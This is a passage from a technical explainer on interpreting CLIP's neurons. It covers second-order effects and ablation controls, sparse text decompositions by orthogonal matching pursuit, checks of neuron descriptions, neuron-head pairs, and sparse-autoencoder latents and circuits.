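The second-order calculation subtracts the neurons' signal but keeps everything that later components did in response to it. The earlier examples of repair and erasure, in which removing a neuron that adds 10 points to a class score costs only 3, show why this matters. If the neuron's points reach the output through an attention head, the class scores are as follows:

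| Network | Intact | Neuron removed, later components respond | Second-order effect subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Erasure | 3 | 0 | −7 |

In the repair case, the second-order drop of 10 points reasonably measures the neuron's contribution to the intact network. In the erasure case, it exaggerates the neuron's influence, because the subtraction removes the neuron's effect but keeps the later component's correction of −7, giving a score the network itself would never produce.

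The comparison in CLIP has the same pattern, with a large drop for second-order effects and a small one for total effects. This is compatible with repair, erasure or a mixture of the two. Other responses could also contribute, such as later heads attending to different patches after the ablation, or longer routes carrying signals that partly oppose the second-order ones.

A larger drop in classification accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that an attribution is more correct. If the researchers had doubled every deviation before subtracting it, accuracy would probably have fallen further, but the doubled values would have been wrong. The ablation shows that the second-order effects contain a lot of information relevant to classification, but not that they measure a neuron's importance better than the total effect does.

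The comparison of variances has a different problem, because the second-order effect of a layer 9 neuron is confined to at most 24 directions, one per later head, apart from small constants introduced by normalization. The total effect includes non-linear responses and can vary along all 512 dimensions of the joint space. A single component would therefore tend to explain more of the second-order variance even if later layers did not compensate at all. The difference between 48.2% and 11.0% may also reflect a real property of CLIP, that changing the same neuron has different consequences in different images. If so, the single direction is easy to interpret partly because the method leaves those differences out.

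### Experiments that would separate the explanations

One useful experiment would restore the missing responses in stages. It would start with the second-order effects of layer 9 ablated, which gives an accuracy of 29.6%. It would then remove the layer's signal from the other routes and let later components respond, one type at a time. The attention weights in layers 10 and 11 could change first, then the MLP neurons in layer 10, then those in layer 11. With all the responses included, accuracy would reach 52.3%, assuming the original experiment recomputed the network as described. The stages where accuracy rose would show which responses account for the gap. Because the responses can depend on one another, the experiment should be repeated with the stages in a different order.

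To distinguish repair from erasure, researchers would also need to compare what each later component contributes before and after the ablation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports this comparison for GPT-2 small, after ablating the three heads mainly responsible for completing a sentence with the right name. Two later heads that had worked against the correct name accounted for 39% of the repair. Other heads had no large negative effect in the intact model but began to support the correct name after the ablation. Since both types of response occurred in the same network, they could both occur in CLIP too.

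The comparison should cover all later neurons, not just those that change most. Rushing and Nanda found that ablating a head noticeably changed about 40% of the neurons in a language model's final MLP layer and changed the rest very little. Many small responses could therefore add up to a substantial part of the compensation.

The drop to 29.6% overstates layer 9's influence if CLIP's later components counteract the layer in the intact model and stop doing so after the ablation. If those components instead contribute almost nothing until the ablation and then supply the missing information, the drop to 52.3% understates what the layer normally provides. Ablating the layer gradually, as Ahmad and colleagues did in language models, would show whether the later components respond in proportion to the loss or only once it is large.

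A size-matched control like the one Kousar and Zia used would help interpret the 29.6% figure. For each image, an experimenter could shuffle the 512 numbers in the vector that the ablation subtracts and check whether accuracy falls almost as much.

These experiments all concern whole layers, but the method is meant to explain individual neurons. A more direct test would be to raise one neuron's activation slightly, recompute the later layers, and check whether the image vector moves in the direction r. Repeating this for many neurons and images would show how well a neuron's second-order direction predicts the effect of changing the neuron's activation.

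## How are neurons described in words, and do the descriptions hold up?

A neuron's direction r lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so the simplest description would be the text most similar to it. But one text is rarely enough, since a direction can point partly towards "snow" and partly towards "holiday". Gandelsman and colleagues therefore approximate each direction as a weighted sum of texts,

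r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ

where the t's are text vectors from a large pool and the weights γ can be positive or negative. This is a sparse text decomposition, "sparse" because m is tiny compared with the size of the pool.

The best set of texts is hard to find. A pool of 30,000 words contains about 34 quadrillion sets of four. *Average performance of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP) for sparse approximation* (2018) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve every case. Gandelsman and colleagues use orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that picks one text at a time and never removes a text it has picked.

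### Orthogonal matching pursuit, step by step

The algorithm tracks a remainder, the part of r that the chosen texts don't yet explain. The remainder starts as r.

1. Compute the dot product of every text vector with the remainder, and pick the text with the largest absolute value.
2. Recalculate the weights of all the texts chosen so far, to bring their weighted sum as close as possible to r.
3. Subtract this sum from r to get the new remainder.
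4. Repeat from step 1 until the list has m texts.

Suppose r = (0.8, −0.6) and the pool has three texts:

| Text | Vector | Dot product with r | Dot product with the remainder after "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| "puppy" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.6 | −0.17 |
| "pet" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | −0.48 |

The algorithm picks "dog" with a weight of 0.8, which leaves a remainder of (0, −0.6). The next choice is "pet", which now has the largest absolute dot product. Recalculating both weights gives

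r = 1.25 · "dog" − 0.75 · "pet"

The weight of "dog" has risen from 0.8 to 1.25, and "pet" has a negative weight even though the neuron doesn't write away from "pet". r is at right angles to "pet", so adding r to an image vector doesn't change its dot product with "pet". The negative weight only cancels the 0.75 units of "pet" that come with 1.25 units of "dog".

The description also depends on the pool. If the pool included "cat" (0, 1), the algorithm would choose it after "dog", and the description would be 0.8 · "dog" − 0.6 · "cat". Both descriptions reproduce r exactly.

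In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) point out that the logit lens amounts to a single step of matching pursuit on one example. On attention heads in the language model Mistral-7B, they found that the logit lens gave noisier and more repetitive word lists than a version of matching pursuit that handles many examples at once.

### Accuracy with 4 to 128 texts

Gandelsman and colleagues tried three pools of texts. One contained the 10,000 most common English words, and another contained the 30,000 most common. For the third, they asked ChatGPT-3.5 to list 40 characteristics shared by almost all images of each ImageNet class without naming the class. This gave about 28,000 different descriptions. They then replaced the direction of every neuron in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 with its text approximation and measured accuracy on a tenth of the ImageNet validation set.

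With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy approached that of the original model. The image descriptions did better than single words when the lists were short, but the gap disappeared as the lists grew. The descriptions had an advantage because ChatGPT wrote them for the same classes used in the test. In their earlier work on attention heads, Gandelsman and colleagues found that class-specific descriptions helped most with short lists, although the class-specific pool was also about eight times larger than the general one.

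The experiment changes only each neuron's direction, r. The amount x(I) that the neuron contributes along that direction still comes from the real activations and attention weights, so the experiment doesn't test whether the words predict which images a neuron responds to.

### What the lists contain

These examples from layer 9 show some of the four highest-ranked texts in each neuron's list of 128. A minus sign marks a negative weight.

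| Neuron | From the image descriptions | From the 30,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Picture with falling snowflakes", "Photograph taken during a holiday service", − "Picture with a bucket in a construction site" | "snowy", "frost", "closings", "advent" |
| 2914 | "Photo that features a stretch limousine", "Image capturing a suit with pinstripes", "Image showcasing a Bullmastiff's prominent neck folds" | "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus", "cabriolet" |
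| 2137 | "Photo with a lime garnish", − "Picture featuring lifeboat equipment" | "refreshments", "gelatin", "sour", "cosmopolitan" |
| 974 | − "Photograph taken during a race", − "Silhouette of a running dog", "Silhouette of hammerhead shark with other ocean creatures" | "runners", "races", − "dolphin", "expiration" |
| 2002 | "Photo taken in a train yard", − "Image featuring snow-covered rooftops" | − "genres", "governance", "gravel", "conserve" |

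Neuron 4 is the easiest to interpret. Even "closings", which seems out of place, could come from notices about schools and roads closed by snow. Neuron 2002 is much harder, and its two lists have little in common.

The two lists for neuron 974 cover the same subjects with opposite signs. Races are negative and sea creatures are positive in the list of image descriptions, while the list of single words has the reverse. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because r and −r describe the same line, and reversing r only reverses the sign of x(I). Two runs that produced opposite signs could therefore explain the pattern. A plus sign in a list means "towards this text" only when x(I) is positive.

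Gandelsman and colleagues use neuron 2914 as an example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to or writes towards several unrelated concepts. Its largest second-order effects are on images of cars and boats, and its list of texts includes both "cabriolet" and "yacht". The neuron could also have a single theme, such as luxury, which would cover the limousine, the yacht and the pinstriped suit. The Bullmastiff doesn't fit this theme, but it is only one of 128 texts.

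A varied list of texts is weak evidence that a neuron is polysemantic. The algorithm returns 128 texts for every neuron and picks each new one to explain something the earlier ones don't, so even a neuron with one clear concept would soon accumulate unrelated words. The images are better evidence because Gandelsman and colleagues chose them by the size of the neuron's effect, without using the list. The 50 images with the largest effects include concepts that the four highest-ranked texts don't cover.

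A stricter test would compare the apparent variety with what chance produces. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proposes such a test for image classifiers. Its index multiplies three scores for a neuron's top images, each calibrated against chance: how cleanly the images separate into clusters, how well the clusters match labelled categories, and how much the clusters differ in meaning according to CLIP. In a ResNet-50, later layers scored much higher than earlier ones. The same test could show whether the cars and boats of neuron 2914 form separate groups.

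### Would random directions do as well?

The accuracy with 128 texts may not show that the lists capture what the neurons do. Because r has only 512 dimensions, any 512 texts whose vectors are linearly independent can rebuild it exactly, whatever the texts mean. *Dictionary descent in optimization* (2015) proves that the error of such greedy methods shrinks exponentially as the list grows, though the guarantee is weak for lists shorter than the number of dimensions.

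By a rough calculation, 128 meaningless vectors chosen from a pool of 30,000 random directions could account for about 93% of the target's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.96 between the target and its approximation. The calculation divides the pool into 128 batches of 234. Each step uses a new batch, adds the direction that best matches the part of the target not yet accounted for, and refits the weights. Orthogonal matching pursuit searches the whole pool at every step, so it should do at least as well.

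With only four random directions from the same pool, the share is about 12%, so short lists are a much better test of whether the words mean anything. These percentages don't predict what would happen in CLIP, because neither text vectors nor neuron directions are spread out randomly. The percentages do show why the result for 128 texts needs a control, and Gandelsman and colleagues report no control with random directions.

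*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest available control, though it decomposes whole image vectors instead of neuron directions. It compares 15,000 common words and two-word phrases from image captions with 15,000 random vectors. The random vectors often matched the original image vectors as closely as the words did, but the words gave far higher zero-shot accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the words capture the meaning in CLIP's vectors but miss other information, such as lighting or camera position.

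This suggests that real words would also work better than random vectors for neurons, at least in short lists. But part of the advantage may simply come from using the same text encoder for the words in the pool and the class vectors in zero-shot classification. A sum of text vectors may preserve the parts of the space that class names use, even if the individual words are poor descriptions. A test could decompose random directions with the real pool of words and ask people to distinguish the resulting lists from those of actual neurons.

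The published words also cover little of each list. The table above draws on four texts out of 128, about 3%, and accuracy was lower with four texts per neuron than with 128. The experiment therefore supports the full lists but provides little evidence about the few words that people read.

Bu and Gandelsman decomposed each neuron in the convolutional CLIP model into 64 words. One neuron responds most strongly to pictures of routers, but its three highest-ranked words are "kobe" (+1.00), "alfa" (−0.98) and "redmond" (+0.91). These weights are nearly equal in size, so no word stands out, and none of the words describes the pictures. For another neuron, whose images show butterflies, the words are sensible and include "wings", "butterfly" and "kite".

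### Negative weights and the gap between images and text

CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the joint space, which researchers call the modality gap. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) measures it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector:

gap = ‖average image vector − average text vector‖

Bhalla and colleagues found that the embeddings of two images, or of two captions, had an average cosine similarity of around 0.3, while the average between images and captions was close to zero. The embeddings of any two texts therefore have a good deal in common, whatever the texts are about.

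Since r describes how a neuron's contribution varies, a constant offset between images and texts doesn't affect it. But the part that all text vectors share still affects the lists. Suppose each text vector is a shared vector c plus something specific to the text. Three texts with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.3 then add 1.8c to the approximation. If r has no component along c, the weights of the other texts must add up to −1.8 to cancel 1.8c, even if the neuron doesn't push the output away from anything.

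Bhalla and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the average image vector from the images and the average concept vector from the texts before decomposing. They also allow only positive weights. In their tests, negative weights made the approximation slightly more accurate but made the words less relevant to the images, as judged against human captions. Gandelsman and colleagues' formula for neurons neither subtracts these averages nor requires positive weights.

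A negative weight is also hard to put into words. Bhalla and colleagues measured the similarity of 71 pairs of opposites in CLIP, and of concepts with and without the word "not":

| Pair | Average cosine, original vectors | Average cosine, after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and its opposite | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Concept and "not" concept | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Descriptions with opposite meanings don't point in opposite directions, since their cosines are not close to −1. So a negative weight on "mountainous" doesn't mean "flat", nor does one on "dolphin" mean "not a dolphin". It is safer to read negative weights as corrections to the rest of the sum unless images confirm that the neuron pushes the representation away from the concept.

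Subtracting the averages doesn't make image and text vectors fully comparable. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) notes that the two sets of vectors also vary in different ways around their averages. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) moved the averages closer together on ten classification datasets. The gap shrank steadily, but accuracy eventually fell. The gap also depends on the model. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* found that it generally shrinks when either encoder gets larger.

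The texts can also be ambiguous. *From What to How* (2025) found persistent errors in several CLIP models, caused by text vectors that did not correspond clearly to one visual concept. The class name "crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine, and it would be just as ambiguous in a neuron's word list.

### Checking a description against images

Gandelsman and colleagues support their lists by showing that the texts match the objects in each neuron's top ten images. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show that such comparisons, though common, test only part of what a description should do. In their example, the test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that responds to pets is active on the first three.

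| Description | Share of active images that fit it (recall) | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron (precision) | Overlap divided by union |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If every image that activates a neuron shows a pet, the descriptions "pet" and "animal" both fit, and an experimenter who looks only at those images can't tell which is right. To reject "animal", the experimenter must also look at animal images that don't activate the neuron.

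Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly removing half of a concept's labels or adding wrong ones. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases, but only five did: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap measure in the table, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall was among the measures that failed. By this standard, the top ten images for neuron 2914 are consistent with "yacht", but they don't show that yachts generally produce a large effect.

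Oikarinen and colleagues mainly study descriptions of what activates a neuron, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues derive theirs from what the neuron writes. The two descriptions can differ and both be correct. For example, a neuron that responds to sleds might write towards "snow" because the two often appear together. If the images that activate a neuron match its list, that is useful evidence that the list isn't arbitrary, but a mismatch wouldn't prove the list wrong.

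*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives the labelling model contrasting images as well as a neuron's top images. For one neuron, the top images show women in various settings and the contrasting images mainly show men, which makes it clear that the setting doesn't matter. Of 600 labels for 200 neurons, an average of 529 were unique with this method, compared with 390 when the model saw only the top images. Unique labels aren't necessarily correct, but these labels also did better at separating the top images from the contrasting ones.

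Another approach is to start from the description and generate new images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses a text-to-image model to create pictures of each candidate label, then measures the neuron's average activation on them. The score for a label k is

score(k) = (activation for k − lowest activation for any label) / (highest − lowest)

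A label scores 1 if pictures of it activate the neuron more than pictures of any other label do. For neuron 2914, the same procedure could show whether yachts, cabriolets and pinstriped suits each produce large second-order effects. The adversarial images that Gandelsman and colleagues generate from their lists are a partial test of this kind.

Researchers can test a unit's effect by activating it directly. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave an image encoder an empty image, switched on one learned feature at a time, and asked the attached language model to describe the image. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to split a layer's activity into components that are each active on few inputs. Combining this method with top-activating images gave the best descriptions. The same experiment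 on single CLIP neurons would test the neurons' word lists more directly than top-activating images can.

### Segmentation with neurons

Gandelsman and colleagues also tested whether the neuron directions could separate objects from their backgrounds. To segment an image of a dog, they selected the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 of ViT-B/32 whose directions had the largest absolute dot products with the text vector for "dog". They averaged these neurons' activations on each patch, rescaled the result from 0 to 1, and counted everything above 0.5 as part of the object.

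The table gives pixel accuracy and mean intersection over union (mIoU). mIoU is the average ratio of the overlap between the predicted and true regions to the total area they cover together.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 69.6% | 49.8% |
| TextSpan decomposition | 76.5% | 58.1% |
| 200 selected neurons | 78.1% | 59.0% |

The neurons outperform the TextSpan paper's decomposition by head and position, but only by 1.6 and 0.9 points. In the published examples, the neuron heatmaps also cover more of the object, while the older method tends to highlight the object's most distinctive parts.

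This result supports the claim that the directions are meaningful, because the directions alone determine which neurons are selected, and the 200 selected are only about 2% of the 9,216 in these layers. It doesn't test the word lists. The conference poster says that Gandelsman and colleagues chose the neurons "according to their descriptions", but the formula in the paper compares the class name with r itself, not with the word list.

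The evidence is limited even for the directions. Raw attention, which ignores the class name, classifies almost 70% of pixels correctly, probably because many ImageNet photographs have one prominent object. The comparison doesn't include a baseline of 200 randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over raw attention comes from choosing neurons by their directions.

### Finding concepts in a single image

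Gandelsman and colleagues do use the word lists to describe individual images. They take the layer 9 neurons with unusually large effects on an image and give each word j the score

score(j) = Σₙ γₙⱼ · ‖φₙ(I)‖

where γₙⱼ is the word's weight in neuron n's list and ‖φₙ(I)‖ is the size of the neuron's effect. If "beach" has weights of 0.5 and 0.2 in the lists of two neurons whose effects have sizes 4 and 5, its score is 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.

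In the published examples, the ten highest-scoring words relate to the objects in the image or to its location. The top word for each image appears in the lists of only one or two of the few dozen active neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that many neurons encode the same concept, unless their lists contain different words for it. Gandelsman and colleagues give only a few examples and no accuracy figures. They acknowledge that other methods can also find the concepts in an image, such as decomposing the image vector directly, as Bhalla and colleagues do.

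## Is a single neuron the right unit to attribute to?

Neuron 2914 has its largest second-order effects on images of cars and boats, and no short text describes both. Better descriptions might help, but the neuron may be the wrong unit, since CLIP's training doesn't require each neuron to represent one concept. One alternative is a smaller unit, the neuron-head pair, which isolates one neuron's signal through a single attention head. Another is to replace neurons with latents, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from the model's activity. Both alternatives produce far more units than there are neurons, so some will seem closer to a single concept just by chance.

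### Neuron-head pairs in CLIP-ResNet

In a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, Bu and Gandelsman studied channel-head pairs in the convolutional version of CLIP, mainly in RN50x16. That model's last convolutional block produces a grid with 3,072 channels at each position. Attention pooling turns each position into a token, adds a vector marking its location, and passes information from the tokens to the class token through 48 attention heads. This gives 3,072 × 48 = 147,456 pairs, which together make up the whole image vector.

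The same decomposition fails for earlier blocks because of the ReLU after each addition to the residual stream. If the stream holds 3 and a block adds −5, the ReLU turns the sum, −2, into 0, and there is no natural way to divide that 0 between the stream and the block. The method therefore doesn't explain how earlier blocks produced the last block's activations.

The table shows ImageNet accuracy when a few directions, plus an average, replace each unit's contributions. RN50x64 is a larger model of the same type.

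| Approximation | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |

The result for neuron-head pairs follows from the algebra, so the rows for neurons are the informative ones. A neuron in RN50x16 sends its signal through 48 heads, along as many as 48 directions, but three directions per neuron recover all but one point of accuracy. One direction is too few for these neurons, but using all 48 pairs to describe each neuron may be excessive.

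Bu and Gandelsman also tested whether a small share of the pairs is enough to preserve accuracy. They ranked the pairs by the size of their largest contributions across 1,000 images, kept the top ones, and replaced the rest with their averages. Keeping the same 20% of pairs for every image lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Keeping 10% of pairs gave accuracy nearly 38 points higher than keeping 10% of whole neurons.

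Both of these 10% selections contain the same number of neuron-head contributions, because a tenth of the neurons with all their heads is a tenth of the pairs. Choosing pairs individually allows every selection that choosing whole neurons allows, and many more, so some advantage was likely. But an advantage of 38 points suggests that the heads use each neuron very unequally. The selection is still large, since 20% of the pairs is about 29,500 units, almost ten times the number of neurons.

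### Butterflies on clothing

Neuron 624 contributes most to images of butterflies. When paired with head 21, it contributes most to images of butterflies on clothing, which Bu and Gandelsman present as a sub-concept of the neuron's concept. The pair's strongest words are "butterfly" (+2.64), "roses" (−1.17) and "grizzlies" (+0.91), and none of its 64 words resembles "clothing". The pair's direction is also much closer to the text vector for "butterfly" than to the one for "butterfly clothing".

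The words and the images may not match because the pair's direction is fixed, so images can differ only in how much signal the pair carries. For a given neuron, that amount differs between heads only because of their attention weights and a constant scale for each head. Head 21 presumably gives more weight to the neuron's active positions when the butterfly is on clothing. The word list describes only the pair's direction, so it can't capture "clothing", which describes when the pair contributes.

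In other cases, the pair has a better word list than the neuron alone. Neuron 2384 responds to routers, but its own list begins with "kobe". The strongest word for its pair with head 35 is "routers" (+2.10), well ahead of "tutorials" (−0.99). A third published pair responds to people, but its list begins with "cnn", "cto" and "varsity".

To find more sub-concepts, the researchers had ChatGPT compare the top images of pairs with those of their neurons, then checked some of the results by hand. They found several sub-concepts in each of six randomly chosen neurons. But they drew these six from only thirty neurons, chosen because their directions were unusually close to some English word, so most neurons may not divide as neatly.

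Pairs are still polysemantic. Even the butterfly and router pairs have an unrelated picture among their top images. Bu and Gandelsman measured how tightly each unit's top ten images cluster in CLIP's embedding space and found far more tight clusters among pairs than among neurons. But there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so pairs could have more tight clusters even if the proportion were no higher.

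Pairs don't account for a neuron's influence on attention either. In CLIP-ResNet, the class token attends very strongly to the last image token, regardless of the image. When neurons were set to zero one at a time, fewer than 18 noticeably changed this pattern.

### Segmentation and dataset shift

Bu and Gandelsman used the neuron-head pairs to divide photographs into labelled regions. For each class name, they selected the 20,000 pairs whose directions were most similar to it. For each pair, they multiplied a map of where the neuron is active by a map of how strongly the head's contribution from each position matches the class name. They then summed these products to get the region for the class. They tested this on PASCAL Context, where one image can contain many classes.

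| Method | Image encoder | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron maps only | RN50x16 | 16.5% |
| MaskCLIP | RN50x16 | 22.8% |
| Head maps only | RN50x16 | 24.7% |
| Neuron-head pairs | RN50x16 | 26.2% |
| SC-CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 40.1% |

The pairs outperform MaskCLIP, an earlier method that also needs no extra training, by 3.4 points. The head maps alone account for 1.9 of these points, so combining them with neurons adds only 1.5. SC-CLIP does much better, but it uses a vision transformer with a finer grid and changes how attention works.

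The main result is weak evidence for what individual pairs mean because it uses 20,000 of them. The 100 pairs per class that best match the class name scored only 20.0%. Most of the 20,000 have directions much less similar to the class name, and they seem to help through their combined maps.

The pairs can also track how common a concept is in a collection of images from year to year. In Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs, the researchers took the five pairs closest to a concept and measured the size of their contributions relative to the whole image vector. They compared this measure with the concept's actual frequency in each year. The average correlation was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". Both properties are easy to see, and a classifier based on CLIP's full image vector might track them equally well. But a single run on each image provides the measurements for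 all the pairs.

### How a sparse autoencoder defines its units

An SAE learns to rebuild a vector x, such as one token's residual stream, from a few active latents. A standard version computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

and training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here z holds the latents' activations, and each column of W_dec is the direction one latent writes. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in the reconstruction x̂. The second penalizes the sum of the activations, which encourages most of them to be zero.

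Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4 whenever a patch shows snow. Representing the patch with these neurons takes two active units with a total activation of 7. A single latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives the same vector with an activation of 5, so its penalty is smaller. But the penalty also makes that activation slightly too small. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at 4.95 instead of 5. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations.

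A fixed k is awkward when some images need more latents than others. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore trained one SAE with many values of k at once, each a power of two, and added up the reconstruction errors. The few strongest latents have to give a rough version of the vector by themselves, and the others add detail. The researchers applied this to CLIP's final image vectors, with eight times as many latents as the vector has numbers:

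| SAE | Latents at zero | Variance unexplained | Classifier predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, λ = 0.003 | 64.9% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 95.0% | 17.2% | 93.0% |
| TopK, k = 256 | 90.0% | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| Hierarchical | 82.9% | 0.7% | 98.7% |

The hierarchical version is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't produce short explanations. About 17% of its latents are active on an average image. Since the dictionary is eight times as large as the vector, that is about 1.4 active latents for every number in the original vector. Zaigrajew and colleagues could verify names for just over 120 concepts, out of thousands of latents. The latents also describe only the finished image vector and don't show which part of CLIP produced it, so attribution inside the network needs SAEs at earlier points.

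### Where a latent is active and what activates it

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the patches where it is most active. But attention mixes information between patches, so the active patch may not contain the relevant object. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) introduce CaFE, a method that traces a latent's activation back through CLIP to the patches responsible for it. In one example, a latent they label "despair" is most active on a patch of floor, but CaFE traces the activation to a pile of spilled pills. The latent responds only when the pills appear together with a frowning face.

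To test CaFE, the researchers started with a blank image and restored patches one by one. The latents became active again much sooner when the patches chosen by tracing were restored than when the patches where the latent had been most active were. The researchers also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14 model by hand. Mismatches between the active patches and the responsible ones were rare before layer 9 but affected about 14% of latents at layer 22. The same mixing of information between patches affects neurons, so labels based on a neuron's most active patches could also be wrong. CaFE identifies what activates a latent but doesn't measure the latent's effect on CLIP's output.

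Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, classify latents by how much they depend on the surrounding image. They take two crops of the same picture, shifted by one patch, and compare a latent's activity on the part the crops share. The pixels there are identical, so if the latent detects something local, its activity should stay in place. The score is the average distance the activity would have to move to turn one crop's activity map into the other's. For most latents the activity stayed in place, but 15% to 32%, depending on the CLIP model, scored above the cut-off for "global" latents.

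The researchers then removed each group separately from the patch vectors and trained new linear classifiers on what was left. For CLIP-B/16, removing the local latents lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9% and the segmentation score from 25.9% to 11.7%. Removing the global latents slightly improved both. The local group was more than twice as large, though, so some of the difference may come from removing more latents. In the largest model, removing either group improved ImageNet accuracy.

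These experiments measure what a new classifier can learn from the remaining information, not what CLIP uses. Ro and colleagues took the patch vectors from CLIP's final layer. CLIP discards that layer's patch outputs when it forms the image vector, so if those outputs are the vectors they used, the latents contribute nothing to CLIP's zero-shot predictions.

### Circuits of latents and circuits of neurons

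*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives the most direct comparison between latents and neurons in CLIP. Its method puts an SAE at every layer of the residual stream and estimates how strongly each latent affects those in the next layer. Starting from the predicted class, it selects the most important latents in the last layer, then the latents in the previous layer that affect those most, and so on back to the input. The selected latents form a circuit, a small network meant to explain the prediction.

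For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contains latents for green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes from layer 6, round fruit in layer 8, and Granny Smiths in layer 9. In a blind test, the researchers and 16 non-experts rated latents more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

The next table shows how much of the class score the circuits preserve compared with an empty circuit, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

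| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected latents | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

In CLIP, the selected neurons barely outperform random ones, while the selected latents preserve most of the score. Some of this advantage comes from sparsity, because most latents are inactive on any given image and leaving them out has no effect. The "neurons" here appear to be channels of the residual stream, since the circuits operate on the residual stream. If so, the comparison doesn't cover the MLP neurons in the second-order method.

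The circuits are less transparent than one would expect from their scores. Each layer has an extra node for what its SAE failed to reconstruct, and this node can appear in a circuit even though nobody knows what it represents. The method also averages each latent over all tokens and skips the attention and MLP blocks. It can therefore show that a "green" latent affects a "round fruit" latent, but not which head or neuron connects them.

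### Splitting a neuron without changing the model

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original units but divides each one according to its inputs. It collects the image patches that activate a unit most and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to those activations. If dogs and violins activate the unit through different inputs, the contributions form two clusters. DUNE creates one subunit for each cluster and divides the incoming weights among the subunits.

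For example, suppose a unit has weights of 2, 3 and 1 on inputs for fur, strings and brightness. DUNE could give the "dog" subunit the weights (2, 0, 0.5) and the "violin" subunit (0, 3, 0.5), splitting the brightness weight because neither cluster clearly depends on it more. On a patch with the inputs (4, 0, 1), the original unit has a value of 9, and the subunits have values of 8.5 and 0.5. The subunits' values always add up to the original unit's value because their weights add up to its weights.

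The main comparison used DINOv2 and measured how similar each unit's top images are (coherence) and how well a one-concept description predicts the unit's activity across the whole dataset (predictability):

| Units | Coherence | Predictability | ImageNet accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| Hierarchical SAE | 52.1 | 30.2 | 82.1% | 88.7% |
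| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

Apart from DUNE, the methods that produce more coherent units than the original ones lose 1.4 to 6 points of accuracy. The SAE with almost perfect reconstruction produces less coherent units. DUNE avoids this trade-off because it doesn't approximate anything. But the SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because they were trained on only two tokens per image, or about 2.6 million tokens, while Han and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million patches.

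DUNE's results also don't transfer directly to CLIP's neurons. The layer in this test has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, which matches the second half of an MLP block. The units that DUNE split would then be the block's output channels, and the neurons from earlier sections would be their inputs. DUNE could split a neuron before its GELU, but the subunits add up only before the GELU, so dividing the neuron's activation among them would require another convention. All of a neuron's subunits would also write along the same line, w, and have the same direction through any given head, so DUNE could separate the car images from the boat images for neuron 2914, but not the words that describe its output.

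Bağcı and colleagues mention other limitations. The method doesn't yet cover attention heads, different neurons can produce subunits for the same concept, and most subunits are weakly active most of the time, so an image has no short list of active units.

### Dictionaries that change between runs

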